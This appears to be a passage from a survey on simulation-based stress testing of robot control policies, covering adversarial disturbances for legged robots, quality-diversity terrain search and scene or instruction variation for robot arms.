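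The program PHYS-FUZZ runs some scenarios at random, predicts how dangerous each remaining one is from the most similar scenarios it has already run, and then runs those it predicts are most dangerous. It doesn't mutate scenarios. It measures danger by the time to impact, averaged over the worst second of the run, so a crash scores zero and a near miss scores slightly more.

In seven days of computing time, PHYS-FUZZ found 56.5% more failures than random choice. It found only 7.0% more than a simpler version that learned just from whether the robot had crashed, so most of the gain came from using earlier results at all. Crashes occurred in about 5% of runs, so the simpler version soon had some to learn from. If crashes were much rarer, that version would take far longer to get its first useful result, and a graded measure should help much more.

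ANYbotics, the maker of the four-legged inspection robot ANYmal, has tested its navigation software with an evolutionary search called Surrealist. The navigation software plans a path around obstacles, and a separate controller moves the legs. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that started with five hand-made layouts of boxes, cylinders and walls. Surrealist then moved, resized and turned the obstacles to make the robot pass as close to them as possible.

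One experimental navigation program reached its goal in 40.3% of the 429 resulting tests. In another 42.2%, a safety function stopped the robot because it was about to hit something. A second experimental program succeeded in 71.2% of the same tests, but that comparison favours it because the search had targeted the first program. When Khatiri and colleagues ran a new search against the second program, its success rate was 68.3%, so it probably does perform better than the first.

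The drop of only 3 points also means the new search found little that was harder for the second program than the old tests. The pilot did not test random changes to the same layouts, so it can't show how many failures came from the search rather than from difficult starting layouts.

The measure also limits which failures the search finds. The first program sometimes did not enter a gap that was wide enough and looked for another route until time ran out. A robot that does this may stay well clear of the obstacles, so a search for small distances scores such failures poorly.

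ANYbotics then used the tool for six months on its released software and four candidates for the next version. All eight engineers who answered a survey rated it effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, although only three had used it themselves. One said that Surrealist had already found every failure they had seen. But field tests of the released software revealed two new types of failure, and the team then asked for simulated tests aimed at them. The obstacles were simple and stationary, and engineers asked for stairs and ramps to be added, so the study provides little evidence about uneven ground.

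### Favouring failures that are likely

A strong enough push will topple any robot, so a search that accepts every fall may return one that would never happen in use. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Researchers first applied it in 2015, to an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) set out the method in full in *Adaptive Stress Testing*.

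The method treats the search as a sequential decision problem. At each time step, an adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a push or a sensor error, the simulator moves forward, and the adversary receives a reward. Over an episode, the rewards add up to

sum over the steps of log p(x | s), plus R if the robot fails or minus d if it does not.

Here x is the disturbance, s is the state of the simulator, and p(x | s) is how likely that disturbance is in that state. R is a fixed bonus for a failure, and d measures how far the robot stayed from failing. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a more likely sequence has a higher sum. If the bonus and the penalty are far enough apart, every failure scores higher than any run without one, and more likely failures score higher than less likely ones.

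Suppose the pushes on a robot follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 N. Leaving out a constant, a push of F newtons adds −F²/800 to the sum. Suppose also that the robot falls after either a single push of 100 N or four pushes of 40 N that coincide with its steps. The single push scores −12.5 and the four pushes score −8 in total. The difference of 4.5 makes the four gentler pushes about 90 times as likely (e^4.5 ≈ 90), so the adversary should settle on them.

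Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, apply the method to a cart that balances a pole. The adversary pushes the cart and loses at least 10,000 points if an episode ends without a failure. They point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other. This limit applies to each sequence separately, and thousands of less likely sequences can add up to a much larger chance of failure, so the method does not replace an estimate of the failure rate.

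The limit also depends on finding the most likely failure overall, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search can settle on one that is only more likely than similar failures. The disturbance model must be accurate too. If real pushes are usually stronger than those in the model, the sequence ranked as most likely may not be the right one to fix first.

Lee and colleagues' search can work without access to the simulator's internal state. The program chooses the seeds for the random number generator that produces the disturbances, and it can return to an earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. From there it tries different continuations, favoring those that have scored well, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, is also used in game-playing programs. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that a neural network trained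 by trial and error found failures that were more likely to occur than those tree search found, and did so more efficiently.

Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems in parallel and rewards failures that occur in only one of them. A developer could use it to find scenarios in which a new walking policy falls but the previous one doesn't. The previous policy's success also shows that the robot can get through those scenarios without falling.

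### An adversary for a walking robot

Developers of walking robots seldom know how likely each push or sensor error is. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, instead set fixed limits on the disturbances, based on experience with robots in the field, and trained a neural network to make an ANYmal fail within those limits. The adversary loses a point for every step until the robot fails, and other terms in its reward guide it towards a fall:

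reward per step = −1 + 0.1 × tilt + 0.05 × shaking + 5 × overload.

Tilt is −1 when the body is level and rises as it tips over. Shaking is the sum of the squared speeds at which the body rolls and pitches. Overload is the sum, across all joints, of how far each joint's torque exceeds its limit, as a fraction of that limit.

When Shi and colleagues rewarded the adversary for lowering the policy's own reward, it failed to make the robot fall. Much of a walking policy's reward depends on things like keeping to the commanded speed. A fall ends the episode and stops the penalties for walking badly, so this adversary did better by keeping the robot upright and making it walk badly.

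An adversary trained only on the reward tends to jump between extreme disturbances, which real sensor errors rarely do. Shi and colleagues therefore added a smoothness penalty that multiplies together a measure of the size of the weights in each layer of the adversary's network. This product limits how sharply the output can change when the input changes slightly, so the disturbances rise and fall gradually.

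They began with a simple policy that has no camera or other view of the terrain. The robot walked over flat ground at 0.4 m/s while the adversary pushed its body with up to 100 N in each direction. For comparison, they ran four standard push tests with the same maximum force:

- a constant push of random strength and direction
- a new random push every two seconds
- a push at full strength in a new random direction every two seconds
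- a single random push lasting 0.2 seconds

None of the standard tests caused a failure in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary made the robot fail every time. The results are compatible, because 1,000 trials without a failure show only that falls are rare under random pushes. The adversary reacts to the robot's movements at every step, and random pushes would almost never match its timing.

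People also struggled to find the weakness. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot, using joysticks to push it and change its sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded, and the robot survived their attacks for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. An adversary limited to five changes a second, without access to the joint readings, needed 1.38 seconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the volunteers, because five minutes is much less practice than a training run in simulation provides.

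### Combining small disturbances

The next target was a much stronger policy that the winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in underground environments. Its developers had trained it to cope with sensor noise and pushes, and it rarely failed in the field. The adversary could apply three kinds of disturbance, each within a tight limit.

| Disturbance | Largest value | What it represents |
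|---|---|---|
| Walking command | 0.5 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways; 0.5 rad/s turning | dangerous instructions from a user or navigation program |
| Error in the sensed orientation | 3° in roll, pitch and yaw | mistakes in estimating the body's angle |
| Force on the feet | 15 N along each axis | stumbling and slipping |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds, so it took at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to the limit. The limits are small for a robot of about 50 kg, since 15 N is 3% of its weight. Shi and colleagues also compared ANYmal's estimate of its orientation with motion-capture measurements and found errors of almost 3° on flat indoor ground. Errors of that size are therefore realistic, but the comparison doesn't show how often they follow the adversary's pattern.

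No single kind of disturbance (commands, orientation errors or foot forces) made the robot fall, but any two together did, so a tester who checked each kind separately would have passed this policy. Moving the camera and changing the light together had a similar, though less extreme, effect on OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Plus.

The adversary also used the terrain. On simulated stairs, it turned the robot at the edge and then made it fall, whereas on flat ground it attacked without turning the robot first. The method is not limited to neural networks. Shi and colleagues also used it in simulation to make a Unitree A1 fall while running a conventional controller, which plans the robot's movements with a physical model.

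### The check on a real robot

Shi and colleagues repeated one attack on a real ANYmal on flat ground, adding errors to its sensed orientation and altering its commands. With orientation errors of up to 2°, the robot stayed up in both simulation and reality. With errors of up to 3°, the simulated robot fell and the real one lost its balance. The team stopped it before it fell completely, to protect the hardware.

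This is good evidence that the weakness was not a simulator error, although the paper does not report the number of real trials. But the team left the foot forces out of the real test because they could not reproduce them accurately on hardware. Those forces represented slips and stumbles, so the test did not cover the disturbances most relevant to slippery and uneven ground.

The team then trained the policy further in simulation, with a 5% chance of meeting the adversary instead of the usual random disturbances. They kept the share low because a policy that is attacked too often can become overcautious. Afterwards the robot followed commands about as accurately as before, and its average speed errors changed by less than 0.01 m/s on all four terrains tested. New adversaries could not make it fall even with orientation errors of up to 5°, in simulation or on the real robot, which an operator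 was also pushing.

In another real-world trial, the original policy quickly lost its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, while the retrained one kept its footing better. Shi and colleagues report no success rates for this trial, so it demonstrates the improvement without measuring it. Still, it suggests that training against small forces on the feet can help on a slippery surface, even though the adversary never changed the friction.

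### Newer adversaries for humanoids

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, built on this work with a Unitree G1 humanoid. Their adversary also controls the timing of its attacks. It receives a fixed penalty for every step on which it disturbs the robot, so it learns to attack when the robot is vulnerable. In one simulated run, the adversary left the robot alone on flat ground, then made it fall with a few disturbances as the robot began to climb stairs. Developers can therefore use the timing of attacks to decide where to look for weaknesses.

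A policy trained with domain randomization succeeded in 94.4% of simulated runs under random disturbances but in none under the adversary, although the random and adversarial disturbances had the same limits. A policy trained against the adversary succeeded in 97.4% of runs under random disturbances and 95.7% under the adversary. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether, like Shi and colleagues, they trained a new adversary for the last test. A new one might find weaknesses that the first had missed.

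They also took both policies onto real terrain, with 20 trials of each policy on each surface.

| Surface | Trained with random variation | Trained against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes (30°) | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs (16 cm steps) | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Across all five surfaces, successful trials rose from 64 to 90 out of 100, too large a difference to be explained by chance. The differences on gravel, sand and grass could each be due to chance when taken alone. In training, the adversary altered sensor readings, motor settings and joint torques but not the ground, so the benefit extended beyond the disturbances used in training.

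Adversarial training is not always the main reason for an improvement. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a two-legged robot under a constant force fell after 4.77 seconds on average with a basic policy, and after 9.71 seconds with one trained against an adversary. But the second policy was also trained on a better model of the linkages in the robot's legs. That model alone raised the average to 8.48 seconds, which accounts for about three quarters of the gain.

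### Searching for failures of robot arms

For a robot arm, the search can change the objects and the scene. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) slightly deforms an object until a policy fails to handle it. A vision-language model helps choose which points on the surface to move, and an optimizer then tries different movements. The method found severe failures in grasping, precise insertion and handling objects with moving parts, including failures that standard evaluations had missed.

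*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024), first released as RoboFail, trains an adversary to change the appearance and layout of the scene around a robot arm. In its simpler form, the adversary picks changes from a list, such as making the table black and then halving the light. It gains points when the arm fails and loses points when the arm succeeds.

The trained adversary then produces a "failure probability" for each change. This is a relative score, scaled so that the scores for all the changes add up to 100%, and not a failure rate. If an arm failed equally often under each of nine changes, an adversary that scored them equally would give each one 11%, whether the arm failed every time or once in 1,000 runs. A tester can use the scores to decide what to run first, but has to count failures in actual runs to get a rate.

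A later version of RoboMD searches without running the arm at every step. It first needs a set of runs labelled as successes or failures. A neural network turns each run's image and description into 512 numbers, placing runs with the same outcome closer together than runs with different outcomes. The adversary moves through this space and assumes that each point has the same outcome as the nearest labelled run. Sagar and colleagues report that the method found up to 23% more distinct weaknesses than vision-language models did.

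This saves simulator time, but the search depends heavily on the labelled runs. A kind of failure unlike any of them may be close to a success in the space and go unnoticed. Sagar and colleagues also acknowledge that some points in the space don't correspond to any physically possible scene. Someone therefore still has to build the scene and run it to check a predicted failure.

### When the search finds nothing

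*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes verification, an attempt to prove that a policy always meets a requirement, from falsification, a search for one case where it doesn't. Falsification is easier and needs fewer assumptions because it doesn't require examining every case. Lee and colleagues note that, for the same reason, it generally can't prove that there are no failures.

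Shi and colleagues' experiments show that an unsuccessful search can be misleading. Their adversary made the robot fall when its reward was designed for that purpose, but not when its reward was the reverse of the policy's own. A team that had tried only the second reward might have concluded that the policy was robust. The retrained policy may likewise have weaknesses that the failed attacks at 5° missed, although those attacks used the method that had succeeded against the original policy.

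A search that finds one weakness can also miss others. In Shi and colleagues' tests, each training run settled on one way of attacking the robot. Changing the reward weights produced other failures, such as the body hitting a front leg or a knee motor exceeding its torque limit, but someone had to think of those failures first. Some search methods instead collect a variety of failures during the search.

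One way to check a search is to run it on a policy with a known weakness. Shi and colleagues trained a policy with pushes mainly from the front and back, leaving it weak against pushes from the side. The first adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the policy resisted those pushes, but a second adversary found that it was still vulnerable to pushes to the right. Replaying only the original attack after retraining would have missed this remaining weakness.

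## Finding many different kinds of failure

A search for the worst scenario tends to find the same weakness repeatedly. Shi and colleagues' adversaries, for example, each converged on one way of attacking the ANYmal. A developer deciding what to fix needs to see different kinds of failure. Quality-diversity search collects them in an archive, a grid in which each cell represents a type of behaviour and stores the hardest scenario found so far for that type.

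Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, applied the idea to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The arm's software predicts which of two bottles the person wants and helps to reach it. The worst scenario, a user who always pushes the joystick the wrong way, is easy to find but unlikely to happen. The archive instead covered combinations of steering noise and distance between the bottles, and kept the scenario in which the arm took longest for each. Surprisingly, when the bottles stood in a column in front of the robot, the arm never reached the right one, even with a nearly perfect user.

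### How the archive fills up

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out the basic method, called MAP-Elites. For testing a robot, it works like this:

1. Run some random scenarios. Put each one in the cell that matches the robot's behaviour, and keep only the hardest in each cell.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its scenario.
3. Change the copy slightly.
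4. Run the robot in the changed scenario, and record how badly it did and which cell its behaviour belongs to.
5. Store the new scenario if that cell is empty or holds an easier one. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 2 until time runs out.

Suppose the ramp robot's archive has one cell for tripping, one for sliding back and one for stopping. The tripping cell holds a scenario with a 25 mm bump. The program copies this scenario and lowers the friction, and the robot slides back a little before it recovers. A search for the worst fall would discard the new scenario, but MAP-Elites puts it in the empty sliding cell, where later changes can turn it into a serious slide.

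According to Mouret and Clune, a cell may stay empty either because no scenario produces its behaviour or because the search failed to find one that does.

Random changes are inefficient when a scenario has dozens of parameters, because most of them don't help. A standard optimizer called CMA-ES draws a batch of scenarios from a distribution around its current position, then moves and stretches the distribution towards those that scored best. An earlier method, CMA-ME, combined this with the archive by scoring each scenario on how much it improved on the one already in its cell. If five scenarios in a row, each with a difficulty of 100, land in the same empty cell, the first scores 100 and the others score zero. The search then moves away, even if a little more searching there would have found a harder scenario.

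Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, introduced CMA-MAE to correct this. Each cell gets a threshold t that rises gradually. A scenario of difficulty f scores

f − t,

and if f is above t, the threshold then changes to (1 − r) × t + r × f, where r is a rate between 0 and 1. With r at 0.5 and t starting at zero, the same five scenarios score 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so the search stays longer before moving on. The thresholds also help when all scenarios are equally hard. Cells that the search has visited often have higher thresholds, which steers it towards the others.

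### Terrain made from eight bumps

In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) used CMA-MAE to test a policy for Cassie, a two-legged robot, in simulation. The policy had learned to walk on stairs, sloped pyramids, randomly rough ground and separate obstacles, and it received measurements of the ground around the robot. In each episode, the robot had 20 seconds to cross a terrain 16 m long and 8 m wide at 0.75 m/s, always facing the goal.

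The height of the ground at any point is a sum over eight bumps:

height(x, y) = sum of w × exp(−(|u| / s_u)^(2p_u)) × exp(−(|v| / s_v)^(2p_v)).

Here u and v are the distances from the bump's centre along its own two axes:

u = cos θ × (x − c_x) − sin θ × (y − c_y)

v = sin θ × (x − c_x) + cos θ × (y − c_y)

| Parameters of each bump | Range | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| c_x, c_y | 6 to 10 m along the terrain, 2 to 6 m across it | position of the centre |
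| s_u, s_v | 0.5 to 3 m | width along each axis |
| p_u, p_v | 1 to 4 | shape of the sides, from a rounded hill at 1 to a flat top with steep edges at 4 |
| θ | any angle | direction the bump faces |
| w | −25 to 25 cm | height, with negative values making a hollow |

The search chooses 64 numbers, eight parameters for each of eight bumps. The p values strongly affect how steep a bump is. A bump 25 cm high with a width setting of 0.5 m slopes at up to 23 degrees when p is 1, and up to 56 degrees when p is 4. Bumps can also overlap, and eight of the tallest in one place would make a platform 2 m high.

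### Sorting terrains by what goes wrong

The cells describe how the robot struggled, not what the ground looked like. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues recorded five penalties: errors in forward, sideways and turning speed, hard contacts between feet and ground, and stumbles, in which a foot hits a vertical surface. They scaled the penalties to similar sizes and divided each by the total.

For example, scaled penalties of 1.1, 0.6, 2.2, 0.8 and 0.3, in that order, add up to 5.0, so their shares are 22%, 12%, 44%, 16% and 6%. Each share falls into one of ten equal intervals. A sixth, yes-or-no entry records whether the robot's pelvis hit the ground, which ends the episode. The six entries define 200,000 cells, but only about 3,500 can hold a terrain because the five shares must add up to 100%.

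Within a cell, the program keeps the terrain with the highest fitness. The fitness comes from 20 episodes with slightly different starting states:

fitness = sum of the average penalties − sum of their standard deviations − 2 × share of episodes without a collision.

The last term is zero if none of the 20 episodes has a collision. Suppose one terrain's average penalties total 8, its standard deviations total 5, and half of its episodes have collisions. Its fitness is 8 − 5 − 1 = 2. Another terrain's average penalties total 6, its standard deviations total 1, and 19 of its 20 episodes have collisions, so its fitness is 6 − 1 − 0.1 = 4.9. If both terrains belong to the same cell, the program keeps the second, although the robot did worse on average on the first.

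Subtracting the spread guards against flukes. A tiny change in how the robot starts can completely change its walk. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) explains that archives tend to collect "lucky" results, because one extreme run can push out a more representative scenario. Suppose a program tries 1,000 terrains once each, and the robot has a 5% chance of falling on each. About 50 terrains would look like certain falls, but a developer who reran them would mostly see the robot walk across.

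The correction worked in the Cassie test. When Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues repeated the search without subtracting the standard deviations, the penalties varied much more across 40 episodes on each resulting terrain.

But the formula also steers the search away from failures that really are intermittent. The last term alone takes 1.9 points off a terrain that makes the robot fall once in 20 crossings, though such a fall could still matter to someone who runs the robot every night. Repeated runs also take a lot of computation. Flageat and colleagues' own method instead uses a quarter of its runs to retest scenarios already in the archive, favouring the most promising ones.

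### What the search found

Each iteration tested 200 terrains 20 times each, or 4,000 episodes, in about 30 seconds. The full search of 1,000 iterations took about eight hours on two consumer graphics cards. It left 930 terrains in the archive, and on 598 of them the robot's pelvis hit the ground at least once.

Cassie's policy may have fewer than 930 separate faults. On the other 332 terrains, the robot collected penalties but its pelvis never hit the ground, and one fault can fill several neighbouring cells if it produces slightly different mixes of penalties. However, the archive was still growing slowly when the search stopped, so a longer run would probably have added more terrains.

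Some of the terrains are obviously dangerous, such as a high platform from which the robot drops and fails to land. An unexpected failure occurred on a narrow platform of one particular width, where the policy consistently turned the robot to one side although it was commanded to face the goal. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues point out that hand-made terrains might never have revealed this, because it happens only at that width. A search that rewarded only falls could also have missed it, but this archive had cells for terrains where turning errors dominate.

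The team then ran the search on a simulated ANYmal. A four-legged robot can knock its legs against things without falling, so they replaced the yes-or-no entry with a sixth share for the number of collisions. An episode ended only if the main body hit something. The search produced 1,129 terrains. On one, the robot walked along an obstacle while straddling it, repeatedly hitting the same shank. On another, an obstacle stopped the robot completely.

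### Training on the archive

To find out whether the terrains were useful for repairs, Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues trained each policy further in three ways. The first version trained only on hand-made terrains, the second on half hand-made and half archive terrains, and the third on half hand-made and half randomly generated terrains. Plain random bumps were usually too easy, so the generator set every bump to its greatest height or depth. None of the archive terrains used for testing had been used in training.

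| Robot and test terrain | Trained on hand-made terrain only | Half hard random terrain | Half archive terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie, hand-made | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Cassie, hard random | 92.8% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Cassie, archive | 74.3% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| ANYmal, hand-made | 97.1% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| ANYmal, hard random | 86.5% | 95.4% | 97.6% |
| ANYmal, archive | 59.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% |

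The biggest gains are on archive terrains, but the training and test terrains there may resemble each other. The hard random terrains are a better check, and policies trained on the archive did slightly better on them than policies trained on hard random terrains. Much of the improvement is possible without the archive, though. For ANYmal on archive terrains, training on hard random terrains gave about 28 of the 32 points that archive training gained over training on hand-made terrain.

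The success rates include any episode without a collision of the pelvis or main body, even if the robot gets stuck behind an obstacle. The average reward, which doesn't have this flaw, also rose on the archive terrains, from 16.6 to 23.3 for ANYmal and from 25.7 to 29.9 for Cassie. After training on the archive, ANYmal climbed over the obstacle that had stopped it, and Cassie walked around the highest platform and dropped from a lower one.

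### Differences that the archive ignores

The variety in an archive depends on what its designer chose to measure. The archive for Cassie puts stumbles and turning errors in separate cells, but it has no measure of slipping. If a slip and a badly placed step produce the same mix of penalties, they fall into the same cell and the developer sees only one of them. Using more intervals would separate more cases but make the grid much larger.

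Testers can also sort the failures afterwards. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), which tests software agents trained by trial and error, groups the recorded trajectories of failed runs by similarity and counts the groups. The tester doesn't have to name the types of failure in advance, but still has to choose how many groups to look for.

The bumps also limit what the Cassie search can find. Even the narrowest is more than 80 cm wide at half its height, so no single bump resembles a cable cover or a loose stone. Overlapping bumps and hollows can leave narrower ridges, but eight of them cannot make a long staircase or a field of gravel. The search never varied friction or stiffness. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues acknowledge that some terrains are unrealistic and that others may be impossible to cross. They ran every test in simulation, so it is unknown whether a real Cassie would also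 turn aside on the narrow platform.

### Robot arms and vision-language-action models

Q-DEG is the most thorough recent test of this kind on robot arms. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it on three policies that do nearly perfectly on LIBERO's Spatial suite. The search algorithm CMA-MAE varied 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, the position and direction of the camera, the position of the light, and the colours of the table and of shiny highlights. If a change made the instruction false, for instance by moving a bowl away from the plate it should stand next to, a repair program moved the objects just far enough to make it true again.

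Zhao and colleagues used the policy's network to define the cells. At the start of each run, they recorded the activity in the network's last layer before it produces movements. They compressed these 1,024 to 4,096 numbers to two, which became the axes of a 100 × 100 grid. Two scenes therefore count as different if the policy processes them differently at the start of a run.

Q-DEG doesn't require anyone to list the types of failure beforehand, but its cells are hard to interpret. A developer can see from a cell in Cassie's archive that the robot mostly made turning errors, but Q-DEG's cells don't correspond to recognizable kinds of error. Two scenes in distant cells may end with the arm missing the bowl in the same way. The two numbers also capture only about half of the variation in the network's activity.

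The program ran each scene four times and gave it a score of zero if the policy failed every time. This rule removes impossible scenes and ensures that each remaining scene has at least one success to learn from later. It also removes many scenes that are possible but very hard. If a policy fails 90% of the time in a scene, there is a 66% chance that it fails all four runs.

With 3,200 runs per search, Q-DEG found hundreds of scenes in which each policy sometimes failed. A search that only maximized failures found about as many for two of the policies, but its scenes were more alike. It found fewer for π0.5, the hardest policy to break. Sampling evenly across the whole allowed range did badly because most scenes were so extreme that the policies always failed. Even sampling found 179 usable scenes for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST.

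Zhao and colleagues then trained each policy further on its own successful runs from these scenes. They tested the resulting policies on the ordinary tasks and on held-out scenes from three searches: Q-DEG, the failure-only search, and random changes close to the ordinary scene. The table shows the average success rate over the four test sets.

| Policy | No further training | Trained on random scenes | Trained on failure-only scenes | Trained on Q-DEG scenes |
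|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.3% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π0.5 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

Variety clearly helps OpenVLA-OFT, but whether it helps π0.5 depends on the test. When the average leaves out Q-DEG's own scenes, the π0.5 version trained on failure-only scenes scores slightly higher than the one trained on Q-DEG's scenes (82.0% against 80.6%), although that average still includes scenes from the failure-only search. Training on Q-DEG's scenes also lowered each policy's score on the ordinary tasks by 2 to 7 points.

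The team also trained a version of π0.5 for a real Kinova arm, which had to move its gripper around the rim of the correct bowl. In 20 trials on each of two tasks, the version with Q-DEG training headed for the bowl more consistently than the other versions. Those often moved to the same wrong spot. The result supports the training method, but the trials didn't recreate the simulated failures one by one.

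The same laboratory has applied the approach to instructions. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive with eight cells, one for each way of rewording a command, such as slang, rare words or needless adverbs. On LIBERO the search filled 97% of the cells, while two simpler methods filled 36% and 33%. The simpler methods did not target the eight styles, so the comparison favours the search. The team included three of the styles because it had already seen such wordings cause failures, which shows how much an archive can depend on what its designers already know.

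Srikanth and colleagues could run only 3 to 12 iterations because these large policies are slow. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, describes a way to reduce the number of simulator runs. A small network learns to predict how a scenario will turn out, and the search fills a provisional archive using its predictions. The simulator then runs a sample of those scenarios, and the results are used to correct the network and to choose which scenarios enter the final archive. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023), in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used this method for a robot arm that shares a workspace with a person, and reproduced failures from the search in real interactions.

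## Scenarios made by generative models, and checks that a test is valid

A search program can only vary what a tester has turned into numbers, so the eight bumps in the Cassie search could never form a long staircase. Generative models, which learn from large collections of text, images or video, can produce scenes that nobody has described with parameters. They can also produce a cup that hangs in the air, a ledge that no robot could climb, or a task that is already complete when the test starts. The tester therefore has more to check before attributing a failure to the policy.

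### Scenes and terrain written by language models

*ReGen* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a robot's action and works backwards to a scene that could have caused it. Given "turn on the faucet", a language model proposes reasons such as rinsing a dish, watering a plant or thawing frozen vegetables. The model then rejects causes that don't make sense and adds suitable objects from the simulator's library. It then writes a short program that sets the starting conditions, the movements of everything else in the scene, and the rule for success or failure. The program checks that the plan is feasible before the simulation starts.

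This lets a tester try one behaviour in many settings and ask "what if" questions. In the version for self-driving cars, one question was what happens if the car in front stops with broken brake lights. The simulator still limits what a scene can be used to test. It doesn't model temperature, so the program only places the frozen vegetables in the scene, and no test can check whether they thawed.

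*SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) generates whole furnished rooms from a written description. One AI agent proposes furniture and objects, another criticizes the result, and a third decides whether to accept it, ask for changes or go back to an earlier version. For most objects, an image generator draws a picture, another model turns it into a 3D shape, and a vision-language model estimates the object's mass and friction. The rooms contained 71 objects on average, compared with 11 to 23 for earlier systems, so a robot arm has to work among much more clutter.

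*GenTe* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) creates terrain for walking robots by giving a vision-language model a library of functions that each make one kind of terrain. Given a written description or a photograph, the model chooses which functions to call and with what settings. A beach, for example, becomes flat ground with a few rocks, soft sand and water to wade through. The terrains are mainly for training, but the team also published 100 of them as a benchmark after people had reviewed them.

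A description of a beach contains no information about the robot's weaknesses. Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FCTS*, base new terrain on the robot's own failures. The method repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy 512 times on each of a fixed set of terrains and find the point where it most often stops.
2. Record the position, the reason the episode ended, the tilt of the body, and the shape of the surrounding 8 m by 8 m of ground.
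3. Give this record to a language model, which writes one terrain that reproduces the failure, one that varies it, and one that combines the two.
4. Train the policy half on the new terrains and half on earlier ones, so that it doesn't forget what it has learned.

Parameswaran and colleagues use a tree search to choose which version of the policy to train next. On medium routes through a scanned debris site, the resulting policies succeeded in 85.8% of trials, compared with 28.4% for the best alternative. On hard routes the figures were 44.7% and 14.9%. Part of this gain may come from selection, because the search produces about 25 versions in a day and they pick the one that does best on the site where they will use it. At a second site with exposed beams, their policy did worse than an alternative on one of the two routes.

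FCTS is a training method, but a tester could use its first two steps unchanged. A record of where and how a robot fell is more useful for a repair than an overall success rate.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, use a language model only for testing. They worked with the Spanish company PAL Robotics on a wheeled warehouse robot. The model receives a map of the warehouse and a requirement, such as keeping a safe distance, and writes a scenario in which two simulated people make the robot violate the requirement. It then checks and corrects the people's paths, receives the result of the run, and revises the scenario.

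On all five routes, this feedback cut the robot's average distance to the nearest person or object by more than half, compared with giving the model no feedback. The written stories became more varied, but in the tests aimed at collisions, the simulated movements became less varied on every route. Very different stories can evidently lead to nearly the same encounter, so testers should judge variety by what happens in the simulator.

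### Rebuilding a real scene from a video

*SimFoundry*, by Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), turns one video of a real tabletop into a simulated copy. The program picks out an object, removes it from the image, fills in the gap and repeats this until only the background remains. It then makes a 3D shape for each object, fits the shapes to the positions in the video, and uses a vision-language model to estimate their masses and friction. This takes about five minutes per object. A physics engine separates any objects that overlap.

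Next, the program can vary the copy by replacing an object, such as a mug, with another of the same kind, rearranging the objects, or proposing a new task that the same objects allow. The copies serve both testing and training, but Ranawaka and colleagues use the variations mainly as training data. The variations would also make good tests, because they can reveal failures that the exact copy does not. When the layout changed, a policy trained only on the exact copy of a scene failed every time at putting away a marker, while one trained on varied layouts succeeded in 16% of runs.

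A scene rebuilt from video is a more realistic starting point than an invented one, but the video doesn't show how slippery or heavy anything is. The friction and mass values are therefore guesses, with the same weakness as GPT-4's guesses about floors.

### Changing only what the robot sees

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, predict how a change will affect a real robot arm without running the arm or simulating its movements. They use an image model to edit ordinary images from the robot's cameras, for example to turn the lighting blue. The image model makes four versions of each edit, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all.

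The policy then processes the edited image, and the program compares the activity inside the policy's network with its activity on ordinary images. If the two are too different, it flags the image as unfamiliar. The prediction is simply

predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images flagged.

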